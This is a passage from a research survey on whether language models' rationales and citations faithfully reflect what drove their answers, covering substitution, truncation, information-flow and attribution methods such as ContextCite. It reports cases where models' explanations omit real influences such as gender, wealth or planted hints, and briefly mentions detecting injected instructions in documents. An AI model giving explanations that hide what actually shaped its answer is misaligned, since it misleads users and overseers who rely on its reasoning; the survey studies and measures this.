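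To avoid this problem, the researchers also examined cases where the two correct verdicts differ. A model that judged both correctly would change its verdict every time. The models changed their verdicts in 21.4% to 53.3% of these cases on ECHR, 33.3% to 66.7% on SCOTUS and 50.0% to 66.7% on ContractNLI. This is better evidence that verdicts often fail to follow the authority, although the ContractNLI figures come from only 10 to 12 cases per model.

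Ordinary mistakes explain part of the shortfall. A model that is right 80% of the time under each authority, with independent errors, would change its verdict in 68% of these cases (0.8² + 0.2²). Qwen3-8B was right in 89% of the original ECHR cases. By the same calculation, it would change about 80% of its verdicts, but it changed only 48%. Mistakes alone probably don't explain a gap this large, unless the selected cases were much harder.

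Some verdicts also change for reasons unrelated to the authority. Rewording the ECHR question without changing its meaning changed 13.8% to 23.3% of the verdicts in five models, while replacing Article 8 with Article 3 changed 31.0% to 58.6%. Depending on the model, rewording caused 36% to 46% as many changes as replacing the article. The article thus seems to have had a real effect, but a smaller one than the raw 31.0% to 58.6%. CaseHOLD had no such comparison, so its few changes might be mostly due to wording.

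Another comparison replaced the real article with a fictitious one. This changed 10.0% to 51.7% of the ECHR verdicts, and in two models it changed more verdicts than the real replacement did. These changes may be correct rather than noise, because a state cannot violate an article that doesn't exist. A model that had found a violation of Article 8 should therefore change its verdict.

The researchers also estimated when each model settled on its verdict. They used the model's internal state at the end of every sentence to predict the verdict, and counted the verdict as settled at the first sentence after which the prediction no longer changed. If a model chose a verdict first and added an authority afterwards, this point should come before the authority first appears, but it never did in any model.

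This finding does not show that the authority influenced the verdict. The prompt required the models to name an authority, and they typically did so in their opening sentence. The method takes its first reading at the end of that sentence, so it could not detect a decision made earlier. Sadhu and colleagues note that, with this design, they can't tell whether there were no early decisions or the method missed them.

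### Changing a concept instead of a word

Explanations often refer to something in the input without quoting it or naming a source. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) introduces a substitution test for such references. The test compares the concepts that affect a model's answer with those its explanations present as influential.

In one example, GPT-3.5 had to choose between two candidates for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. It chose the woman in 74 of 100 trials. The researchers then swapped the candidates' genders and left the rest of the question unchanged. The model chose the 54-year-old, now described as a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations frequently cited age, skills and personality but never gender.

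To apply this idea more widely, Matton and colleagues use a second language model to list the concepts in each question and write versions in which one concept is different or missing. They collect 50 responses to each version and calculate three quantities:

- Causal effect (CE) = the average of D(P′ ‖ P) over the edited versions. P is the distribution of answers to the original question, and P′ is the distribution for an edited version.
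- Explanation-implied effect (EE) = the average share of explanations that present the concept as an influence, over the original and edited versions.
- Faithfulness = the Pearson correlation between CE and EE across the concepts in a question.

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. For each possible answer, one multiplies its probability in P′ by the natural logarithm of its probability in P′ divided by its probability in P, then adds the results. For the nursing question, this gives:

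0.70 × ln(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.74) = 0.42

Gender therefore had a CE of about 0.42 and an EE of 0. Faithfulness is 1 if the explanations cite concepts with larger effects proportionally more often, and negative if they tend to cite the less influential ones.

A question about two volunteers at a bake sale gave a negative score. A low-income man was asking for help with measurements while a rich man was checking the oven, and the model had to decide which was generally incompetent. GPT-4o almost always answered that this could not be determined.

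| Concept | Effect on GPT-4o's answer (CE) | Share of explanations citing it (EE) |
|---|---|---|
| What the men were doing | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| What they had signed up for | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Their wealth | 0.64 | 0.00 |

The explanations attributed the answer to ambiguity in what the men were doing. But when the researchers removed the references to wealth, GPT-4o frequently chose the man who asked for help. The mention of wealth had apparently contributed to its refusal to choose, possibly because developers train models to avoid answers based on stereotypes.

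The correlation for the three rows is −0.5. Matton and colleagues report −0.34 because their statistical model also uses data from the other questions, which makes estimates from so few concepts more stable. The 90% credible interval is still wide, from −0.92 to 0.28.

They also tested 30 medical exam questions, but only removed concepts instead of changing them. One question concerned the long-term treatment of a young woman who had collapsed and was refusing food. The note that she was alert and oriented had the largest effect on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answer, with a CE of 0.32. The model's explanations never mentioned this note and always cited her vital signs, which had a CE of only 0.07.

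The first discrepancy is good evidence of an omission, but the second is weaker evidence of a false attribution, because other details in the question may have made the vital signs redundant. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method can fail when concepts are correlated, and suggest changing several concepts at once.

Average faithfulness on the medical questions was 0.50 for GPT-3.5, 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On 30 questions about social bias, the averages were 0.75, 0.56 and 0.62. The intervals overlap heavily, so these results don't establish a ranking of the models. The method also relies on GPT-4o to edit the questions and judge the explanations, and GPT-4o sometimes makes mistakes.

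In *Towards Transparent Reasoning*, McMillan, Dominici and colleagues (2025) applied the same measure to three other models, using 20 questions from each dataset. GPT-4.1-mini's score on the social bias questions was 0.61 when it reasoned before answering and 0.42 when it explained afterwards. On the medical questions, the scores were 0.17 and 0.06, and both intervals included zero. With samples this small, the individual edits are more informative than the averages. For example, swapping the nurses' genders identifies a specific influence that the explanations left out.

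## Cutting the rationale short

A truncation test leaves the passage in the prompt but shortens the rationale. If the model still gives the same answer, it did not need the missing part of the rationale to reach it. Such studies usually test whole rationales or single steps, and do not single out quotations or citations.

### The procedure and its relatives

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, introduced the test. They applied it to a chat model with 175 billion parameters, using eight sets of multiple-choice questions:

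1. The model writes a rationale, usually three to six sentences long, and then chooses an answer.
2. The researchers cut the rationale after each sentence in turn, and also remove it entirely.
3. They put each shortened version in place of the original and make the model choose an answer immediately.
4. They count how often this answer matches the original one.

In a related test, another model inserts a mistake into one sentence of the rationale, and the tested model continues from there. In one question, 30% of the people in an invented group own a TV, and 24% of those own at least four. The task was to find what share of the whole group owns at least four. The model's original rationale correctly reached 7.2%. With 24% changed to 20% in the rationale, the model calculated 6%, which was not an option, and chose 4.67%. The question still contained the correct figure, but the model used the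 incorrect one from its rationale.

Each score below is roughly the share of answers that changed, averaged over every point where the researchers cut or altered the rationale.

| Questions | Truncation | Inserted mistake | Accuracy without rationale | Accuracy with rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra (AQuA) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| Logic (LogiQA) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
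| Easy school science (ARC Easy) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The rationale had a large effect on the algebra answers and almost none on the easy science answers. On the logic questions, it often changed the answer but barely improved accuracy.

Lanham and colleagues also replaced the rationale with a string of dots. This gave no improvement over having no rationale, so the rationale's benefit came from its content and not from the extra computation that a longer text allows. Paraphrasing the rationale left accuracy almost unchanged, which suggests that its exact wording didn't matter either.

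On seven of the eight sets, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after writing a rationale more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. Lanham and colleagues suggest that larger models can more often answer without reasoning in writing. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern when they forced early answers from two newer models trained to reason at length, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. On MMLU questions, which mostly require recall, the forced answers usually matched the final one from the start. On graduate-level science questions, they matched much less often at first, then more often as the rationale progressed.

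Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* that the answer often settles in a single step, well before the rationale ends. Later steps then leave the answer's probability unchanged. A quotation that first appears after that step is unlikely to have affected the answer, even though it comes before the answer in the text.

As in a removal test, the altered text may itself change the answer. *Broken Chains* (2026) found that incomplete rationales can harm performance in mathematics, so a model may change its answer just because the text breaks off.

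### Two ways to misread the result

Truncation tests whether the rationale affects the answer, not whether the quoted evidence does. It compares P(X₁, R₁) with the same probability after part of R₁ is removed. The prompt in both cases is X₁, which contains the passage, so the comparison cannot isolate the passage's effect. The rationale can affect the answer without the passage doing so, and vice versa.

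In the earlier example, a memo gives the date of next month's staff meeting. The model quotes the memo in its rationale but can also read the date from the prompt, so cutting the whole rationale leaves the answer unchanged. The answer still depends on the memo, which is the model's only source for the date.

Suppose a passage gives the dates on which the Titanic sank and the First World War ended, and the user asks how many days apart they were. The model quotes both dates and counts the days in its rationale. Cutting the rationale off before the counting changes the answer to a wrong number. But the model learned both dates in training and could do the same calculation without the passage.

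| What the researcher does | Date of the staff meeting | Days between the two events |
|---|---|---|
| Removes the rationale and keeps the passage | Same answer | Different answer |
| Removes the passage and lets the model write a new rationale | Different answer | Same answer |

Using truncation to test the quoted evidence would give the wrong result in both cases. Editing the rationale can also mislead. Deleting the quoted dates from it while keeping the calculation might not change the number of days, even if the passage was the model's only source for the dates, because the model could read them again in the prompt.

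### Forecasts made before any reasoning

The first case resembles what Sarfati and colleagues found in July 2026 with EF-32B, a larger relative of the forecasting model in their article-removal experiment. They gave EF-32B an empty reasoning section and made it answer immediately, with the news articles still in the prompt. They ran each question ten times this way and ten times with normal reasoning.

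The immediate answer matched the model's most common answer after reasoning on 67% of the test questions. On two sets of questions from a different news source, the figures were 64% and 56%. Reasoning improved accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points on the test questions, and less on the other sets. When the immediate answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it 4% of the time and led to the same wrong answer 72% of the time.

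Some of the mismatches may be due to chance. In the smaller EF-8B, the most common answer to a question accounted for at most 66% of runs, even when the model reasoned normally every time. A match also doesn't prove that the rationale had no influence when the model did write one, because the prompt and the rationale may each have been sufficient for the same answer. This is the same problem of redundant evidence.

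The results also don't show that the model ignored the articles. EF-8B, a different model, was right on 86% to 94% of questions when the articles mentioned the correct answer and on about 26% to 33% when they did not. Questions with the answer in the news may be easier for other reasons, and EF-8B may not be representative of the model tested here. Still, the most natural reading is that the articles shape the forecast before the rationale begins.

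### Do the stated steps carry the answer?

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested individual steps of a rationale. They took questions a model had answered correctly, altered one step of its rationale, deleted everything after that step and had the model continue. The altered step might contain a wrong number, a reversed conclusion or a confidently stated wrong answer. The table shows how often the model then gave a wrong final answer.

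| Model | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Exam questions (MMLU) | Hard reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

Gemma and Llama followed the altered step more often on the problem sets they found harder. The types of alteration also differed between sets, but that doesn't explain the whole pattern, because wrong numbers misled Gemma in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics and 64.5% on a harder set of arithmetic problems. The DeepSeek model, which was trained on the outputs of a reasoning model, resisted most alterations and did not show the same steady increase.

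The figure for hard reasoning is probably too high. In a random sample of Gemma's responses, two annotators found that 24% of the hard reasoning responses had followed the error, while the program had counted 44%. The annotators' rates for exam questions and school mathematics were 15% and 0%, so the ranking of the three tasks stayed the same.

When a model ignores a wrong number in its rationale, it may be reading the right one in the question, in which case it relies on the evidence but not on its own copy of it. When a model follows an altered step, the alteration may have misled it even if the original step was unnecessary. This is especially likely when the new text asserts a wrong answer.

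*Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026) studies steps that are closer to quotations. Each prompt contains a list of facts about invented names, in the form "The r of X is Y", and a question that requires linking two to six of these facts. The model writes each intermediate name as a numbered step, so every step copies a word from the prompt. Because the names are invented, the model cannot know the answer from training.

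The researchers replaced one copied name with another from the prompt and had the model continue. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, gave the answer implied by the new name in 88.2% of cases. The researchers then used activation patching, which left the visible text unchanged but replaced the model's internal state at the copied name with its state from a run where the step contained the other name. The model gave the answer implied by the other name in 76.9% of cases, compared with 11.3% when they patched a random position.

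Both results suggest that the model usually worked from the copied name. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that editing the text overstates how often this happens, by 11.4 percentage points on matched cases. Patching may understate it, because they patched one layer at a time and the original name could still influence later words through earlier layers. Even patching the underlying fact in the prompt produced the implied answer in only 83% of cases.

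But harder questions don't always make a model rely more on its written steps. The patching result for Qwen3-4B stayed between 75% and 79% however many facts the question required. For the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, it fell from 68.4% with two facts to 29.7% with six.

### Shuffling the words

A rationale can also help a model that doesn't follow its argument. In *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?*, Wang and Wei (2026) had one model write a rationale, shuffled it, and gave it to a model that had to answer the question. In some pairings, the same model wrote the rationale and answered the question. The table shows accuracy for one pairing on 1,500 examples.

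| Rationale in the prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.9% |
| Complete and in order | 84.2% |
| Sentences in random order | 83.5% |
| Blocks of three words in random order | 78.3% |
| All words in random order | 69.6% |

The complete rationale raised accuracy by 34.3 points. When all the words were shuffled, 57% of this gain remained, and when three-word blocks were shuffled, 83% remained. Wang and Wei found the same general pattern in eight pairings and three datasets.

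They also tested simpler explanations for the benefit. Wikipedia passages on the same topic, of about the same length, gave almost no benefit. Removing sentences that stated the answer, or words that occurred in the correct option, made little difference. When the researchers replaced those words with words from a wrong option, the model chose that option only 6% to 8% of the time. The benefit therefore did not come mainly from copying the answer.

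A quoted phrase may help by placing a few relevant words next to each other, even if the model doesn't treat the quotation as a premise. Wang and Wei did not separate words copied from the question from words the rationale added, so their results don't show how much quotations contribute. The results do show a drawback of measures that ignore word order, such as Jaccard similarity. Jaccard similarity would be the same for the complete rationale and the fully shuffled one, even though accuracy differed by 14.6 points.

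Their experiment also tests how a model reads a finished rationale. The order of the steps may matter more while a model is writing the rationale, because each step can then determine the next.

### When the rationale screens off the prompt

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, describe what a faithful rationale would have to do. Information that matters to the answer should flow from the prompt into the rationale, and from there to the answer. With X for the prompt, R for the rationale and A for the answer, they set three conditions:

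- Sufficiency: H(A | R) is low. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, so a reader who has only the rationale can predict the answer.
- Completeness: I(X; A | R) ≈ 0. I is mutual information, the amount that one thing reveals about another. Once the rationale is known, the prompt reveals almost nothing more about the answer.
- Necessity: changing R changes A.

A rationale is complete if, once we know it, also knowing the prompt doesn't help us predict the answer. If a hint in the prompt affected the answer but left no trace in the rationale, knowing the prompt would still help, so the rationale would be incomplete.

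Quoting makes the first two conditions easier to meet. In the staff-meeting example, the rationale contains the sentence with the date, so anyone can predict the answer from the rationale alone, and the memo adds nothing to the prediction. This is true even if the model took the date directly from the memo and did not use its quotation, which only a test of the third condition could detect.

Jia and colleagues estimate the last two conditions by preventing the model from reading part of the text when it answers. With D for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, as before, and p for the model's distribution of answers:

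- Dependence on the prompt = D(p(A | X, R) ‖ p(A | R))
- Dependence on the rationale = D(p(A | X, R) ‖ p(A | X))

A faithful rationale should score low on the first measure and high on the second. To check this, the researchers compared two models on questions where a hint had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%, so they expected Qwen to depend more on its rationale, but the second measure gave the opposite ranking.

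This may be because the rationale is redundant. If Qwen repeats the hint there, hiding the rationale changes little, because the hint is still in the prompt. The researchers prefer a gradient-based measure, which estimates how sensitive the answer is to small changes in each token and compares the totals for the prompt and the rationale. It ranked the two models as expected, but a single pair of models is a weak test.

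### A rationale can matter and still leave something out

A rationale can fail one of the three conditions and still shape the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* tested this on rationales that omitted a hint the model had followed. Replacing the rationale with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% for one small model with one kind of hint.

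The study also measured the hint's indirect effect, the part that passes through the rationale. When the hint was a professor's opinion, this effect raised the probability of the hinted answer in all three small models and on all three datasets. The language model that checked for mentions of the hint missed about two-thirds of them, which could have undermined the first result. But that result held when the researchers kept only rationales with none of the hint's wording.

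This is good evidence that such rationales affect the answer, but not that they accurately describe what influenced it. A hint could influence the answer through a rationale that quotes a passage and never mentions the hint, and a truncation test would show only that the rationale mattered. Conversely, Lanham and colleagues point out that a rationale written after the model has settled on its answer may still describe the reasons correctly.

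### Testing the tests

In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) checked whether these tests can distinguish a faithful rationale from an unfaithful one, an ability they call causal diagnosticity. In one example, they added "Rihanna is a researcher" to the prompt and asked whether Rihanna is a singer. The model should answer no. They supplied one rationale stating that she is a researcher and another stating that she is a lawyer. Only the first matches the planted fact, so a good test should give it a higher score.

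The table shows how often each test did this for two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. A test that assigned scores at random would get 0.5.

| Test | Simple facts (Qwen / Gemma) | Counting objects (Qwen / Gemma) | Several reasoning steps (Qwen / Gemma) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | 0.76 / 0.84 | 0.57 / 0.72 | 0.47 / 0.44 |
| Filler | 0.83 / 0.89 | 0.63 / 0.84 | 0.68 / 0.59 |
| Inserted mistake | 0.53 / 0.43 | 0.61 / 0.58 | 0.54 / 0.40 |

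Filler did best overall, while truncation did no better than chance on questions requiring several steps. These scores measure how far the probability of the answer fell. When the researchers recorded only whether the answer changed, as Lanham and colleagues had done, truncation and filler scored between 0.44 and 0.50 in Qwen on every task. Truncation may also have scored lower because the researchers kept only the first third of the characters, which often left an unfinished sentence.

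The comparison is narrow because the two rationales can differ by a single word, and truncation was not designed to detect which one matches a planted fact. An overlap score would probably do well on the Rihanna example, because only the matching rationale repeats "researcher" from the prompt, but that would not show that the score measures whether the model used the evidence.

An audit from July 2026 compared such tests with human judgments. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, used rationales that annotators had labeled as faithful or unfaithful. They used AUC (0.5 is chance) to measure how well different signals identified the unfaithful ones. Simply knowing that the answer was wrong gave 0.696. This matched or beat every purpose-built measure they tested, partly because 69% of the unfaithful rationales led to wrong answers. (In an earlier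 version of the labels, the share was 52%.)

A language model prompted to judge the rationales did better, scoring 0.782 on the full set. But it was less reliable for incorrect answers (0.679) than for correct ones (0.830), and most of the unfaithful rationales came with incorrect answers.

One of the purpose-built measures deletes each step of a rationale in turn and records how much the probability of the answer changes. It scored 0.349, which is worse than chance, because the answer tended to depend more on individual steps when annotators had labeled the rationale unfaithful. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has really solved a problem can reach the answer again when a step is missing. A model may be less able to do this when its rationale was built to justify a particular answer.

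Human labels don't record what caused the answers, and the annotators probably knew which answers were wrong. Angdembay and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on cases where a hint had turned a wrong answer into the right one but the rationale never mentioned the hint. The deletion measure again did worse than chance, at 0.389 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.251 for Qwen2.5-7B. But the faithful rationales in this comparison came from problems that the models had solved without a hint, so the models could more easily do without any one step. They acknowledge that the result supports their explanation of the reversed scores more than it shows that the measure generally ranks unfaithful rationales above faithful ones.

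## How attribution methods compare with quotation

An attribution score estimates how much each part of the input contributed to the output, whether or not the model quoted that part. Researchers calculate it from the model's probabilities or internal state, so unlike an overlap score, it can differ between two models that write the same answer and quotation. Attribution methods calculate different quantities, so their scores support different conclusions about how a model used the input. Most of the studies below score sentences or passages in the input and do not examine verbatim quotations.

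### Leave-one-out scores

The simplest method removes one source at a time, where a source may be a sentence, a paragraph or a document. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, define the score of source sᵢ as:

Leave-one-out score = log p(R | Q, C) − log p(R | Q, C without sᵢ)

Here R is the response, Q is the question and C is the full set of sources. If removing a sentence lowers the probability of the response from 0.90 to 0.45, the score is ln 2, or 0.69. If the probability doesn't change, the score is 0.

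The researcher keeps the original response and calculates its probability under the shortened prompt, instead of having the model write a new answer as in a removal test. This avoids random variation between runs, but the result depends on which part of the response the researcher scores. Suppose a model writes, "According to the passage, 'Kampala is the capital of Uganda', so the answer is Kampala."

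- **Scoring the whole response:** Without the passage, the model would be unlikely to write that exact quotation. The score is high even if the model would still have answered "Kampala".
- **Scoring only the final word:** The probability of each word depends on the words before it, which still include the quotation. "Kampala" remains almost certain, so the score is near zero even if the passage was the model's only source.

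In the earlier notation, scoring only the final word compares P(X₁, R₁) with P(X₀, R₁). Unlike a removal test, this leaves out any effect the passage had on the answer through the rationale. Scoring the whole response also scores the quotation, so a high score for a quoted passage may show only that the passage caused the quotation.

Leave-one-out scores are also expensive, because a prompt with 100 sources requires 101 runs of the model. Liu and colleagues reduce the cost in several ways:

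- They reuse the calculations for the text before the removed source, which saves about half of the work.
- They score whole paragraphs first, then score sentences only in the paragraphs that matter most.
- They have a smaller model from the same family score the larger model's response.
- They use the smaller model to discard unimportant sources, then score the rest with the larger one.

Combining these methods can make the calculation more than 300 times faster. On one set of questions, scores from Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters had correlations of 0.88 and 0.94 with those from a 70-billion-parameter model. But a smaller model has usually memorized fewer facts, so it may sometimes need a passage that the larger model could have done without, even when the average correlation is high.

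### ContextCite

Leave-one-out scores can miss redundant evidence, because another source may make up for the one removed. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, address this by removing random groups of sources. For each shortened prompt, they calculate the probability p of the original response, or of a chosen statement within it. They then fit this equation:

log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

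Each v is 1 if the prompt contains its source and 0 otherwise. Each weight w is that source's attribution score, and b is the estimate with no sources. The left side, called the logit, can take any value, so it suits a linear equation better than a probability, which must lie between 0 and 1.

Suppose a prompt contains three sentences, and the third never affects the response:

| Sentences in the prompt (with or without sentence 3) | Probability of the response | Logit |
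|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.95 | 3 |
| 1 only | 0.73 | 1 |
| 2 only | 0.50 | 0 |
| Neither | 0.12 | −2 |

The equation that fits these results is −2 + 3v₁ + 2v₂ + 0v₃, so the sentences have scores of 3, 2 and 0.

ContextCite fits the equation with LASSO, a form of regression that sets the weights of unimportant sources to zero. LASSO works well when only a few sources matter, and it greatly reduces the number of runs needed. In one example, Cohen-Wang and colleagues used 32 random removals to score 98 sentences about Antarctica, and two sentences accounted for most of the response.

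The earlier example of two redundant passages shows the equation's advantage over leave-one-out. The leave-one-out scores are only 0.01 and 0.02, while fitting the equation to all four prompts by ordinary regression gives weights of 2.1 and 2.2. The fit is rough, since the equation predicts a probability of 0.39 with neither passage, when the actual probability is 0.20.

But randomly removing passages cannot remove what the model learned in training. If the model gives the answer a probability of 0.94 with neither passage, the weights fall to 0.01 and 0.18. Cohen-Wang and colleagues consider this correct, because a statement that came from memory should not be attributed to the context. However, the weights would be just as low if the model could have answered from memory but took the answer from a passage.

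ContextCite has a clear advantage over quotation when text influences a model without being quoted. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested it on prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in a document. ContextCite ranked the injected text as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. The model could not have learned these instructions in training, so it could not have relied on memory instead of the injected text.

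### Attention, gradients and divergence

Attention scores can be computed without removing any sources. As a language model processes each token, it combines information from earlier tokens, and its attention weights determine how much each earlier token contributes. Many separate components, called attention heads, do this in every layer. A simple attribution score adds up the weight on a source's tokens across all heads and layers.

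A large attention weight shows that information could have passed from the source, but not that it affected the answer. In tests by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, attention came close to ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) gives each attention head its own weight, chosen to predict the effect of removing a source. Its scores were about as good as those from methods that need much more computation. Because they approximate removal scores, they probably have the same problem with memory.

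Gradient methods estimate how much a tiny change in the numbers that represent each input token would change the probability of the response. Cohen-Wang and colleagues add up the sizes of these gradients over a source's tokens. The total measures sensitivity to small changes, so it can differ from the effect of a large change, such as deleting a whole sentence.

*Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale* (2024) compared attribution methods with rationales that models extracted from the input when prompted, which is a more direct comparison with quotation than most studies make. The attribution methods reflected the models' predictions more faithfully than the extracted rationales did, but faithfulness was hard to evaluate when a model classified poorly or kept giving the same label.

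Divergence methods compare the model's probabilities for every possible next token with and without a source. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, use the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ D(P ‖ M) + ½ D(Q ‖ M), where M = ½(P + Q)

P and Q are the two distributions, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A sentence's score is the sum of these values over all tokens in the response. Suppose "Kampala" has a probability of 0.90 with or without a passage, but the remaining 0.10 moves from "Gulu" to "Entebbe" when the passage is removed. The leave-one-out score is 0, while the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.07. The divergence detects an effect of the passage that leave-one-out misses, but the passage did not make "Kampala" any more likely.

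Li and colleagues tested this method on four models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. On average, it was about 10.7% more accurate than the methods they compared it with, including ContextCite and a gradient-based method. They counted a result as correct when the dataset listed the top-ranked sentence as supporting the answer. This tests whether the sentence supports the answer, so it can't establish which method best identifies what a model used.

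### When the model already knows the answer

In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (July 2026) tested the problem with memory directly. They trained three open models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, on additional cybersecurity texts. They then gave each model multiple-choice questions with six passages, three from texts it had trained on and three from texts it had not. They tested four attribution methods: ContextCite, AttriBoT, TracLLM (which adapts leave-one-out to long inputs) and TokenShapley (which uses the model's internal representations).

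The training changed which passages the methods ranked highest. Agreement between the rankings before and after training ranged from 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical rankings. Scores from the three methods that use the probability of the response also tended to fall.

A passage becomes less necessary once the model has learned its contents, so a score that measures the effect of removing the passage should fall. Trinh and colleagues regard this instability as a failure, because the passage still supports the answer after the model has learned the same facts. This is a failure only if the score is supposed to measure support, or to show where the model got the answer on that occasion.

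Their second test is more informative. They converted each method's scores into a prediction of whether the model had trained on a passage. The best result was 52% correct, where random guessing would give 50%. A low score can mean that the passage was irrelevant or that the model had already learned its contents, and the scores did not distinguish the two. However, the labels record only which texts the model had trained on, not which source it used for a particular answer.

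Trinh and colleagues also explain why standard evaluations missed the problem. Researchers usually judge an attribution method by removing its top-ranked sources and measuring how far the response's probability falls, or by checking whether its scores predict the effect of other removals. Both tests rely on removing text, so a method can do well on them even if it can't detect that the model is relying on memory.

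### Ten methods on the same claims

The substitution test instead labels each claim by whether the model kept the claim's original value when the passages contradicted it. *Cited but Unused* used these labels to compare ten methods on the same claims.

The comparison uses AUROC, called AUC in earlier sections. It is the probability that a method gives a higher suspicion score to a randomly chosen claim from memory than to a randomly chosen claim from the passages, so 0.5 is chance. The table shows averages over six models.

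| Method | What it measures | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen–Shannon divergence at the disputed value | How far the passages change the probabilities for that token | 0.79 |
| Change in entropy at the disputed value | How far the passages change the model's uncertainty about that token | 0.79 |
| ConSens | How far the context changes the likelihood of the text | 0.70 |
| Sentence likelihood | The same kind of contrast, over the whole sentence | 0.67 |
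| Sufficiency | Whether the cited text alone preserves the claim's likelihood | 0.67 |
| Leave-one-out, total | The combined effect of removing each passage separately | 0.62 |
| Leave-one-out, maximum | The largest effect of removing one passage | 0.61 |
| Necessity | The effect of removing the cited text | 0.59 |
| Entailment | Whether a passage supports the claim | 0.51 |
| TrustMargin | Whether likelihoods favor memory or the retrieved evidence | 0.46 |

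The top methods concentrate on the token that the experiment changed, such as the year in "released in 1977". Averaging over a sentence dilutes this signal with words that would be likely anyway. The researchers also ran ContextCite on Qwen2.5-7B, with 64 random removals per claim. Its AUROC was 0.507 (95% confidence interval 0.413 to 0.605), no better than chance.

*Cited but Unused* explains the weak passage-level results by distinguishing how much a passage contributes to a value from where the model got the value. Removing a passage takes away its support for a value but doesn't make the model choose between that value and a competing one. If the model can get the same value from memory or another passage, the value's probability barely changes, whichever source the model originally used.

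This convincingly explains why the methods did poorly on this task. They may still measure contribution well, because their developers did not design them to predict what a model would do when its memory and the passages disagree. For most methods, the researchers also reimplemented the quantity the method computes instead of running the published system. They did not test attention or methods that read the model's internal state, so the comparison doesn't show how those rank.

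### Knowledge and use

Even the best methods in the comparison may not have detected use. The researchers measured the model's uncertainty about the disputed token separately with and without the passages. With the passages in the prompt, the AUROC was between 0.45 and 0.58 in five of the six models, and the confidence intervals included chance. Without them, it was between 0.68 and 0.83 in the same models, about as good as the full contrast. (The sixth and smallest model had only six claims from memory, too few for a reliable result.)

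The useful information therefore came almost entirely from the model's confidence before it saw the evidence. That confidence measures what the model knew, but a model can know a fact without using its memory of it to answer. In the substitution test, Qwen2.5-7B usually followed the edited passages even when it could recall the original value by itself.

If the score measured use, it should also work on claims that the model already knew. The AUROC was 0.651 on those claims, compared with 0.812 on claims that the model did not know and 0.776 overall. The method was therefore weakest in cases like the Kampala one, where a reader most needs help.

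A practical detector would face two further problems. First, the token to examine would not be identified in advance, and scoring every number in an answer lowered the AUROC on Qwen2.5-7B from 0.760 to 0.668. Second, claims from memory were uncommon, so most warnings would have been wrong. Even among the most suspicious claims, at most 45% came from memory in any model. Warnings could still be useful if missing a claim from memory is much worse than checking a sound citation.

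### Why entailment performed at chance

*Cited but Unused* attributes entailment's poor result to the way models choose citations. If a model answers from memory and then cites a passage that agrees, an entailment checker will find the claim supported, as it would in the Kampala case. But this can't explain the poor result if the checker was given the edited passages, because those passages contradicted every claim from memory.

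The main test compared each claim with all the retrieved passages and kept the highest entailment score. A second test, on Qwen2.5-7B, used only the cited passages and had an AUROC of 0.532. There, the paper states that the contradiction was in the text the checker read, so the cited passages must have been edited. The paper is less explicit about the main test, but its worked examples also pair claims from memory with edited passages.

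The cited passages contained the claimed value for 96.5% of the cited claims from the passages and none of the 35 claims from memory. A good checker should have found the two groups easy to tell apart, but this one gave a higher average entailment score to the claims from memory (0.329), which the passages contradicted, than to the claims from the passages (0.214).

The more likely explanation is that it missed contradictory numbers. A simple search for the claimed value in the cited passage would have had an AUROC of about 0.98, according to the paper's figures. Three other checkers also performed near chance, but all four were similar classifiers, so stronger language models might do better. Researchers already study this weakness. *NumPert* (2025), for example, tests whether language models can reject claims whose numbers don't match the evidence, and one of its prompts includes a warning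 to look for such mismatches.

The broader conclusion of *Cited but Unused* still holds for ordinary prompts, because showing that a passage supports an answer doesn't show that the model used the passage. The experiment with edited passages is not evidence for or against that conclusion.

### Overlap inside the model

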